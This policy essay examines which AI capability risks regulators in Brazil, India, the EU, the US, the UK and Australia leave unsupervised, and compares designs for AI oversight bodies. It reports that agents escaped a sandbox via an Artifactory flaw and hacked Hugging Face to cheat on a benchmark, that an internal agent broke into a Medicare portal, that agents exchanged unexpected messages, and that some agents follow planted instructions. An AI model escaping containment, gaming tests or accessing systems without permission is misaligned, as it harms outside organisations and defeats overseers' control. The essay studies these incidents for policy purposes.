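Brazil's Senate passed bill 2338 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would create a national system of AI regulation with the data protection authority, the ANPD, as coordinator. Sector regulators would keep control in their own fields, so the central bank would oversee banks' use of AI and the health regulator would oversee AI diagnostic tools. The ANPD would have full power to write rules, inspect and punish where an activity has no sector regulator.

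This authority is almost purely residual. The ANPD also has relevant experience. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the order about two months later, after Meta agreed to tell users more and make it easier for them to object.

Anatel, the telecom regulator, offered itself for a leading role in digital regulation and pointed to its much larger staff and its experience inspecting companies. Regulators with established sectors wanted to make sure a coordinator could not overrule them there. The Senate's text gave them most of what they wanted, which probably helped the bill pass but weakens the coordinator. If the central bank and the ANPD disagreed about a model that both banks and hospitals use, the ANPD would have to persuade the central bank. Anatel's objection about capacity is harder to dismiss, because a legal duty to examine every danger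 no other regulator has claimed achieves little without people who can test a model. Nobody in Brazil will have that duty until the bill becomes law.

In July 2023 India's telecom regulator, TRAI, recommended creating an independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India. The government had asked it about AI in telecommunications, but TRAI concluded that a framework for one sector would not be enough. A regulator protecting its jurisdiction would not usually propose an authority for the whole economy, unless it hoped for a role in the new structure.

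India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued AI governance guidelines in November 2025 that rely on existing laws and regulators. They provide for a governance group to coordinate the regulators, an expert committee to advise the group, and an AI Safety Institute to do research and testing. None of these three bodies has statutory power over a model's developer. The existing agency closest to having such power may be CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency. Since 2022 it has required organisations to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. CERT-In could learn of an incident quickly, but it doesn't approve models before release.

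India also had to decide what a competition authority may do about privacy. In 2021 WhatsApp told its users to accept new terms on sharing data with its parent company, now called Meta, or leave. The Competition Commission opened an investigation. WhatsApp objected that its privacy policy was already before the Supreme Court and that data protection was outside the commission's remit, but the courts let the case continue. In November 2024 the commission fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees, about $25 million, for abusing its dominance, and banned WhatsApp from sharing users' data for advertising for five years. An appeal tribunal upheld the fine a year later but removed the ban. The tribunal accepted that competition law can treat a loss of privacy as harm to consumers even though another statute protects personal data.

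The Supreme Court had gone the other way in a 2018 telecoms case, ruling that the Competition Commission must wait for TRAI to settle technical questions under telecom law before investigating an alleged cartel of phone companies. The difference makes practical sense because TRAI was an established regulator already handling a case, whereas India's data protection board was not yet operating when the commission fined Meta. Deferring to the board would have left WhatsApp's users waiting for it to start work.

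That reasoning helps only where some agency has a plausible claim to jurisdiction. The commission had one over WhatsApp's terms, but it would not have one over a model that can write ransomware. India's IT ministry could convene its governance group to discuss such a model and ask the developer for help, but it could order the developer to change the model only if it found that power in a statute written for something else.

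## Which capability risks does no regulator supervise?

India has a ministry that can discuss a dangerous model but can't order anyone to change it. The same problem exists in richer countries with more AI specialists. Supervising a risk requires a body with a duty to examine it, access to information, staff who can judge the risk and the power to order a correction. In the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, no body clearly meets all four conditions for any major capability risk, though the EU's AI Office comes closest.

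Experts in Australia reached a similar conclusion about their country. In *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (Journal of Cyber Policy), lead author Greg Sadler says "no regulator is addressing the risks of general-purpose AI". Nobody disputed that the medicines regulator should oversee AI in medical devices, or that the aviation regulator should oversee AI in aircraft. The experts thought four of the five broader threats they assessed had at least a realistic probability of causing harm in Australia within five years.

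Five capability risks make a useful test:

- **Biological weapons.** A model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus.
- **Cyberattacks.** A model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network.
- **Agents acting against instructions.** An agent could do something its operator never wanted, such as hacking a website to finish a research task.
- **In-house models.** A developer can run a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it at all.
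- **Open-weight models from abroad.** Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own computers, so the developer can't switch it off.

These categories overlap, because an in-house model can also be a very good hacker.

EU law is least certain for in-house models, because a model still in testing may not count as placed on the market. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, according to a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The duties to test a model and report incidents may therefore begin only when it is released.

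In the table below, "yes" means at least one body in that place meets the condition. "Partly" usually means officials see what the developer chooses to share, and a question mark means the answer is uncertain.

| Place and risk | Duty to look | Information | Staff | Power to correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | | | | | |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Marcelin |
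| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Cornelißen |
| Agents against instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Euronews |
| In-house models | No? | Partly? | Yes? | No? | Huxiu |
| Foreign open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Stan |
| **United States** | | | | | |
| Biological weapons | No | Partly | Yes | Yes? | Congressional Research Service |
| Cyberattacks | No? | Partly | Yes | Yes? | Executive Order 14409 |
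| Agents against instructions | No | Partly | Yes? | Yes? | Curi |
| In-house models | No | Partly | Yes? | No? | Huxiu |
| Foreign open-weight models | No | Yes | Yes | Yes? | CAISI |
| **United Kingdom** | | | | | |
| Biological weapons | No | Partly | Yes | No | Narayan |
| Cyberattacks | No | Partly | Yes | No | Business committee |
| Agents against instructions | No | Partly | Yes | No | Cabinet Office |
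| In-house models | No | Partly? | Yes | No | Business committee |
| Foreign open-weight models | No | Yes | Yes | No | Cavanaugh and Camilleri |

The American rows make supervision look stronger than it is, because different agencies meet different conditions. CAISI has the testers, California's emergency office receives the reports, and the Commerce Department has the export controls that took a model off the market in June, but no single agency has all three.

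The EU's AI Office has a duty to supervise general-purpose AI models, but its officials choose which cases to pursue. However, the EU's 2025 code of practice for these models names biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as risks that developers must assess, so the office can't easily treat them as another regulator's responsibility.

Open-weight models are easier for officials to test than closed models, because they need nobody's permission, but much harder to correct. In September 2025, CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents built on one of them were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The AI Office could order the developer to withdraw such a model, but not everyone who has a copy would delete it. American export controls don't help with a model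 already abroad. Commerce can ban dealings in technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, as it did with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024, but a ban would probably deter businesses more than criminals.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament.

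Early on 19 June, the agent tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run instructions on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, created a small test file, and retrieved public and unpublished data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

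OpenAI did not notice the breach for weeks. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, after going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI waited another 29 days, until 10 September, to email an address that Services Australia, the agency which handles Medicare payments, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the email the next afternoon, twelve weeks after the breach.

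OpenAI told Services Australia about the incident, apparently without a legal duty to do so. Australia had no mandatory reporting of AI incidents. According to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, the country's Privacy Act requires organisations to assess suspected data breaches quickly, but Services Australia could not assess a breach it didn't know about. California's law on frontier models also seems not to have applied. It requires developers to report a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a few other kinds of incident, but none of these clearly covers an agent reading files on a foreign server.

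After OpenAI emailed the Australian government, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute. The people best able to judge a misbehaving agent were among the last to hear of it. The official inquiry by the prime minister's department, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, explains part of the delay. Australia's tested procedures were designed for malicious hacking, not for an accident like this one, and officials were unsure whether the incident was new.

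OpenAI investigated itself, Services Australia checked its own server, and the prime minister's department reviewed the government's response with help from security agencies and the AI Safety Institute. Australia had no body with power over AI developers that could have taken part.

Services Australia could repair its portal, but nobody in Australia could order OpenAI to change the agent, watch its internal models more closely or report sooner next time. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and listed changes it had chosen itself.

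On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator would be able to penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Legislation is due in 2027. Some of the recommendations are cautious. One is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. The Australian Computer Society asked who would do the testing and how anyone would know the testers were capable.

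### The attack on Hugging Face

The Medicare breach came to light because of a more dramatic incident in July. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, used only internally, could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks based on real security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the models in a "sandbox", a closed environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

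The models looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. They got out through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a tool that stores software packages, then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to cheat. OpenAI's technical report attributes much of the activity to the research model. It says the agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems and used login details that other organisations had left exposed.

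Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. On 16 July, it announced that an automated attacker had breached some of its systems and said it did not know which model was responsible (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Five days later, OpenAI said the attacker was its own.

It is doubtful that any law required OpenAI to report the attack to a regulator. The EU requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but this duty may not cover an unreleased research model, and LawAI found no duty under the similar definition for AI systems. The AI Office has a firmer basis with GPT-5.6 if OpenAI had released it in Europe by then. Lawyers could dispute every part of California's rule, which requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens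 outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the attack together. The AI Office later asked questions, and American consumer officials demanded documents. Nobody ordered any changes during the attack or in the weeks after it. The AI Office's enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI came forward. OpenAI wrote its own plan for stronger isolation and closer monitoring.

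Two earlier incidents had been warnings. In May, agents used Artifactory to exchange messages in ways that OpenAI did not expect, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. According to Huxiu, outside safety specialists found that staff had noticed the messages in May and let the training continue. A regulator that received reports of near misses would have had two chances to ask about the agents' behavior. It might still have missed the danger, since strange messages between programs can look like an ordinary bug.

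OpenAI also states in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, so it could have caught the attack with tools it already had. Its customers were better protected from its public models than outsiders were from the models it was testing. Models inside the company should have stronger safeguards than public ones when they are more capable.

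### What has the AI Office done with its powers?

The AI Office moved quickly at first. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Huxiu reported more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though the Commission did not publish the full list.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", Cornelißen reported. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests concerned two incidents, the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered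 documents, but the office considered them insufficient.

That is an advantage over Australia, which had to rely largely on what OpenAI was willing to say. The Commission can fine a company that ignores the AI Office's request or gives misleading answers. But a request for information is only an early step, and by early December the Commission had announced nothing further. It had not fined a developer or publicly ordered anyone to change or withdraw a model. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so this does not yet show reluctance to act. Private pressure may also have had some effect, since the Commission said it was in close contact with both companies.

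Staffing is a bigger worry. The evaluation unit has 36 staff, about one for each developer that received a request. The whole office had more than 125 people in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy staff. An evaluator has to read the company's answers, design tests for several kinds of danger and argue with engineers who know the model far better. The office can hire outside experts, and many of the 30 or so developers don't make models that need close attention, but it would probably still struggle to investigate two or three of the largest developers at once.

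The legal dispute over in-house models could also stop an investigation, even if the office had enough staff. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers such models. The office can argue that it does, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, so a developer's duties could cover early tests of a model that it later sells. Stan also describes the office as able to evaluate models before release. But the argument is weaker if the developer never sells the model, and the research model behind much of the July attack was for internal use only. No court has ruled on the question.

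### Three kinds of failure

A risk can go unsupervised because no regulator has power over it, because a regulator has power but no duty to use it, or because a regulator has both but lacks the staff or access to do the job. Lack of power is the most common reason in the table, accounting for seven of the 15 combinations of place and risk.

| Failure | Where it occurs | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
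| No body clearly has the power | All five risks in the UK; in-house models in the US and, on a narrow reading of the AI Act, in the EU | 7 |
| A body may have the power but has no duty to use it | The other four risks in the US | 4 |
| A body has power and duty, but perhaps too few staff | The other four risks in the EU | 4 |

The count is rough. Five of the seven cases are British, and all five follow from Britain's single decision not to legislate. Without them, missing power would be the least common failure. If the AI Office wins the argument over in-house models, the total drops to six.

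The differences between jurisdictions are more reliable than the totals, and each jurisdiction would need a different remedy. More funding would help the EU's AI Office most, but Britain's AI Security Institute still couldn't stop a model release if its budget doubled.

In-house models are the only one of the five risks that no authority in any of the three jurisdictions has clear power to correct. Both incidents involved in-house models, which supports the table, but two incidents are a small sample. The sample may also be skewed toward in-house models, because OpenAI disclosed more about its internal accidents in 2026 than it had to, while a beginner who used a released model to learn about viruses might leave no trace that anyone would report.

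The theory of bureaucratic reputation predicts these cases fairly well. No established regulator in these jurisdictions hired a team to test models for dangerous capabilities before a law required it. The bodies that do test them, CAISI and the AI Security Institute, are new and have no reputation in another field to protect. It is less clear whether the older regulators avoided the work or had no legal basis for it.

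### Do other laws already cover these risks?

Opponents of new supervision can point out that existing law already covers some harms from dangerous models. Someone who uses a model to make a weapon commits a serious crime almost everywhere, and a company whose agent damages a computer can be sued. The Commerce Department has stopped a model with export controls, and government testers have found dozens of weaknesses before release without any power to compel access. A new regulator could make companies more guarded. The two incidents also did little lasting damage, as far as anyone knows, and the Australian prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor.

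This is a good argument about people who misuse released models. Criminal law deters them and gives the police power to act, and no AI regulator could replace that. The argument is weaker for the 2026 incidents, because nobody intended either attack.

Crimes involving computers usually require intent, and a company can truthfully say it had none if it never meant its agent to break in. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that even Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent". Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. The Australian review recommended exploring a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model they developed. The home affairs minister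 said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Such an offence would cover negligence much better, but the fact that ministers want it suggests they don't think existing law is enough.

Liability does not depend on intent in the same way, because a victim can sue for carelessness. The threat of damages gives developers a reason to secure their tests, but the victim has to know who was responsible. Services Australia did not know for twelve weeks that anyone had broken in, and Hugging Face could not identify its attacker until OpenAI came forward. Damages also depend on the size of the loss, so even an alarming near miss costs a developer very little. A release that started an epidemic could do more harm than any company could pay for.

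Export controls are poorly suited to these incidents. They govern who gets access to a technology, and nobody outside OpenAI had access to the research model. The statute does not clearly treat an agent in California as exported when it breaks into a server in Australia. The controls could have stopped OpenAI from sharing the model with foreigners, but not from testing it carelessly in the United States.

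Voluntary cooperation has the best record of the four. OpenAI searched its own logs for incidents that no outsider had noticed, told the Australian government and published a technical report on the July attack. A regulator could not easily have found the Medicare breach among billions of runs. A new law would do harm if it discouraged companies from looking for incidents. The Australian review recognises this risk and recommends exploring legal protections for developers and others who promptly report incidents and near misses.

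But OpenAI also chose when to report, whom to tell and how much to say. It waited 29 days and wrote to a public inbox. A developer with less to gain from a good reputation might not have looked at all. The AI Office could demand more when it found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient, but the Australians could not. Voluntary testing before release would not have helped either, because the July attack happened during a test of that kind and the agent in the Medicare portal was never on sale.

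## Which ways of dividing authority would leave fewer gaps?

If a law required developers to report incidents, somebody would still have to receive the reports and act on them. Governments could leave that to existing regulators that meet in a forum, or make one of those regulators the lead and give it residual authority. They could also put a central office in charge of models and national bodies in charge of uses, create a new agency, or set up an industry body that a public agency supervises. Britain has a forum, South Korea has a lead ministry, and the EU has a central office. The new agency and the industry body are still only plans for AI, so the arguments about them rely heavily on analogies with other industries.

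### How far does sector expertise go?

Existing regulators know their fields. A medicines regulator, for example, understands how doctors will use a diagnostic tool, which a new AI agency would have to learn. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, extends this argument to frontier models. Under its proposal, Congress would charter several private evaluation bodies, each overseen by an agency that already deals with the danger being tested. The body that tests for hacking risks might answer to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and the one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI, the testing center in the Commerce Department, would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for the tests.

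This works less well for a model that resists its developer's instructions, because no existing agency covers that subject. The proposal lists loss of control among the risks but doesn't suggest an agency to handle it. It also acknowledges that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, which is how AIG ended up with a weak supervisor.

Regulators don't always apply their expertise to AI, even in the sectors they already oversee. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told a House committee that official guidance for banks leaves out generative AI and AI agents, so banks govern their riskiest systems themselves. Existing rules may not fit AI either. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Joseph Hall asks what could replace proof of intent if an AI agent committed a financial crime that no person had planned.

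A forum lets regulators pool what they know, but it can't do anything that its members have no power to do. At a conference that Brookings summarised, one speaker recommended the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main American financial regulators, as a coordinator for AI in finance. But Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, calls such committees cumbersome.

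Residual authority solves that problem in principle, and a legislature can add it to an existing system with a few clauses. But the lead regulator still has its existing duties, and if Carpenter is right about reputation, it will put them first. A central office for models avoids this because it has no other work, and it also keeps scarce specialists together. However, any case involving both a model and a product then needs two authorities, and in the EU's version nobody else can step in when the office declines a case.

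### The case for a new agency

In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, proposes a five-member American commission. Under his proposal, the commission could investigate companies, demand regular disclosures, write rules, impose penalties and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. It might also have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation. Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should pay for it.

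In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call for a single, broader agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection, because AI depends on personal data, cloud computing and app stores. In their account, "regulatory debt" builds up when a government keeps stretching laws written for other industries. They point to June's export controls on Anthropic, which the Commerce Department lifted within weeks, after informal negotiations.

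The diagnosis is persuasive, but a broad mandate is risky because the agency will be tempted to pursue a privacy case with a million victims over slow tests of an unreleased model. An agency that supervised only frontier models would not face that choice.

A new agency could also reproduce the old gap if its statute sets the wrong trigger for oversight. The AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, notes that American drug regulation begins when a company markets a drug. It asks whether the AI market should include every company that develops AI internally, which might include even Walmart. A threshold based on computing power or tested abilities would exclude Walmart but still cover a developer's in-house research model.

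The other worry is that a single regulator is easier to capture or disable. An industry has to win over only one set of officials, and a president has to replace only one set of leaders. The FTC's reversal over Rytr's review-writing tool shows how quickly an agency's view of a capability can change with its chair. Having several regulators gives some protection, but only if more than one of them has power over the danger. That is rarely true of capability risk today, so this worry is a better argument for keeping state enforcers alongside a new agency than for having no new agency.

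### Why Congress can't easily protect an agency from the president

For about 90 years, Congress could bar presidents from firing members of regulatory commissions without a good reason. The Supreme Court ended that for the FTC on 29 June 2026, ruling six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The majority reasoned that these are all executive powers, that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, and that the president must therefore be able to dismiss the people who use it.

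The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which now look precarious. On the same day it decided *Slaughter*, the court upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, but it cited a distinct historical tradition that an AI commission could hardly claim. Sunstein thinks Congress probably could not make an AI commission independent, though he doesn't rule it out. A president could publicly promise not to fire its members without cause, but no court would enforce the promise.

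Congress can also require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party, but both can backfire. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 and could not decide their cases. An AI commission without a quorum could not issue an emergency order. A president can also dismiss the minority members, as Trump did at the FTC.

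According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*, the Supreme Court majority said Congress may still set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. Congress might therefore create an independent body to test AI models and report its findings to Congress, much as GAO audits federal programmes. This body could warn about a model but could not order anyone to change it.

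### A self-regulator and the agency behind it

Supporters of a "FINRA for AI" think an industry body could recover some of this lost independence. Thomas's design, the most detailed, would require every American developer with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations to join. A charge on computing providers would fund the body, which could pay engineers about $1 million a year. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and only the board could remove its members. Even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests.

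In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy say a body of this kind could be reasonable. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. They worry that companies would pay their own examiners, as bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies before 2008. They would let industry fund shared testing equipment but not decisions about what "safe" means. They also want guaranteed access to models, and warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies.

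FINRA can't work without the SEC, because it enforces statutes passed by Congress and the SEC can add to its rules or delete them. The courts also require public supervision. A federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Notice & Comment, a Yale law journal's blog, explains that expulsion would have closed Alpine's securities business, which a later review could not undo. A private body that blocked a model's release might face the same objection, so the agency supervising it would have to judge the model quickly and well. Thomas thinks that the SEC knows how to supervise such bodies but lacks the technical experts and security clearances, and that a new supervisor should grow out of CAISI.

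Supervision of that kind tends to expand. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the stock exchanges to govern themselves while the government kept its "shotgun" behind the door. In 1975, after gaps appeared, Congress gave the SEC much more control. The Cato Institute piece concludes that an AI body powerful enough to block releases would come under the same close control and lose the speed it was created to provide.

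Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes further and argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its officials enforce federal law without a proper appointment. FINRA (2023) has told Congress that the federal government appoints none of its board members, officers or employees. The appeals court in Alpine's case did not decide whether this is constitutional. If Morgan is right, Congress could have the supervisor appoint the board, as the SEC appoints the board that oversees auditors. But the president can have that board's members removed without cause, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (2025), so the same arrangement would remove Thomas's main safeguard.

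FINRA's record is disputed too. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote Better Markets as finding "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even though the SEC oversees it. Irwin (2012), in *Self-Regulation of the Retail Securities Markets*, recalls that neither FINRA nor the SEC responded to Bernard Madoff's fraud until he confessed. The former Treasury official Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulation within a wider system of public rules, which Congress has not written for frontier AI.

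The number of members also matters. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, while an AI body might have fewer than ten important members. Thomas expects rivals to want one another examined, which is plausible where they behave differently, but they may prefer not to address a weakness they all share, such as loosely contained tests of unreleased models.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis proposes overseeing AI without a federal regulator. An independent board would write safety standards, and auditors would check that developers follow them. He models this on international accounting, whose standard-setters began in 1973 as a body run by the profession. Under pressure from the SEC, they became full-time and left their firms in 2001. More than 140 jurisdictions now require their standards.

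No president could fire such a board, and several countries could share it. But companies must follow accounting standards because governments require it, so the plan would still depend on governments. An auditor could report that a developer had skipped a test, but could not stop the release. The audits would also need reliable tests, and the Council on Foreign Relations authors say there is "no settled science of frontier assessment".

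### Five smaller devices

Legislators can add some useful parts to any of these designs.

**Residual authority.** After AIG's failure, Congress let the Financial Stability Oversight Council place nonbank financial companies under the Federal Reserve if their troubles could endanger the financial system. The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, including AIG. One of them, GE Capital, sold much of its business, partly to escape this supervision. MetLife persuaded a court to cancel its designation in 2016, and the council had released the other three by October 2018. The power worked for a while, but the council was free not to use it, so an AI version would need to include a duty to act. *Governing AI Without Agencies* points out that American judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of its statute, so the law would also need precise wording.

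**Mandatory referral.** Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bank regulators must refer a lender to the Justice Department if they have reason to believe the lender has a pattern of discriminating against applicants. Some referrals have led to lawsuits, though the department sends many back to the regulator. A similar rule for AI would require a consumer authority to pass on evidence that a chatbot can hack. It would not help if the first agency failed to notice the danger, or if no agency was looking at the model.

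One option is a single office for AI incident reports. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of aviation mistakes and near misses on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. It removes names before sharing them, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Pilots and others have sent in well over a million reports, which suggests they trust the system. Nobody can cleanly separate its effect on safety from that of better aircraft and training. AI developers in the United States will report to separate offices in California and New York, with different deadlines. In the Australian case, a single office would at least have avoided the need to email a public tip-off address.

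One option is a deadline for settling disputes between regulators. When European data protection authorities disagree about a cross-border case, their joint board normally has one month to decide, or two if the case is complex. In 2021 the board took about eight weeks to settle the dispute over Ireland's WhatsApp fine. But no such deadline applied to the Irish investigation, which had started in December 2018. A deadline also needs a consequence if it isn't met. Thomas would let the supervisor demand a rule from the industry body by a fixed date and write its own if the response was inadequate.

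Regulators could share technical staff. American bank regulators have run a joint programme since 1977 to review large loans shared by several banks. The regulators all use the same review of each loan, so the banks get one answer. The programme's long life suggests that agencies find it useful, but does not prove that it catches more bad loans. Because few people can test frontier AI models, sharing staff is probably the quickest improvement, though every agency would then repeat any mistake the shared team made.

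### One dangerous model under five designs

Suppose a developer's own tests show that a new model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The model is not in any product yet.

| Design | Who must act first | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators with a forum | Nobody | There is no product, so no regulator has a case |
| Lead regulator with residual authority | The lead regulator | Its statute covers only AI in use, or it has no testers |
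| Central office for models | The central office | In-house models fall outside the law, or staff are too few |
| New expert agency | The agency | Its powers begin at sale, or the president tells it to wait |
| Self-regulatory body under a public agency | The body's examiners, then the agency if the developer resists | The developer has not submitted the model |

Under the forum, a testing institute might learn of the ability if the developer chose to share it, and could then warn ministers. Under the other arrangements, someone has the job of finding out, at least if legislators write the law well. In South Korea, the developer of a model above the computing threshold must assess the risk and report to the ministry. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk. The AI Office then learns that the model is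 large, but not what it can do.

In the self-regulatory version, whether examiners would test a model kept in-house depends largely on whose plan Congress follows. Thomas's examiners would test it. Under the plan from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, so examiners might never see a model that its developer didn't plan to release.

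Something similar happened in April 2026, when Anthropic decided that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release. Gadinis recounts that it limited the model to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, then widened access in July after the federal government agreed. Anthropic acted first because no one else knew of the danger. The same would be true under all five designs, so a duty to report dangerous test results immediately may matter as much as the choice of who receives them. With such a duty, even Britain's ministers would learn about the model before its release, though they still couldn't block the release.
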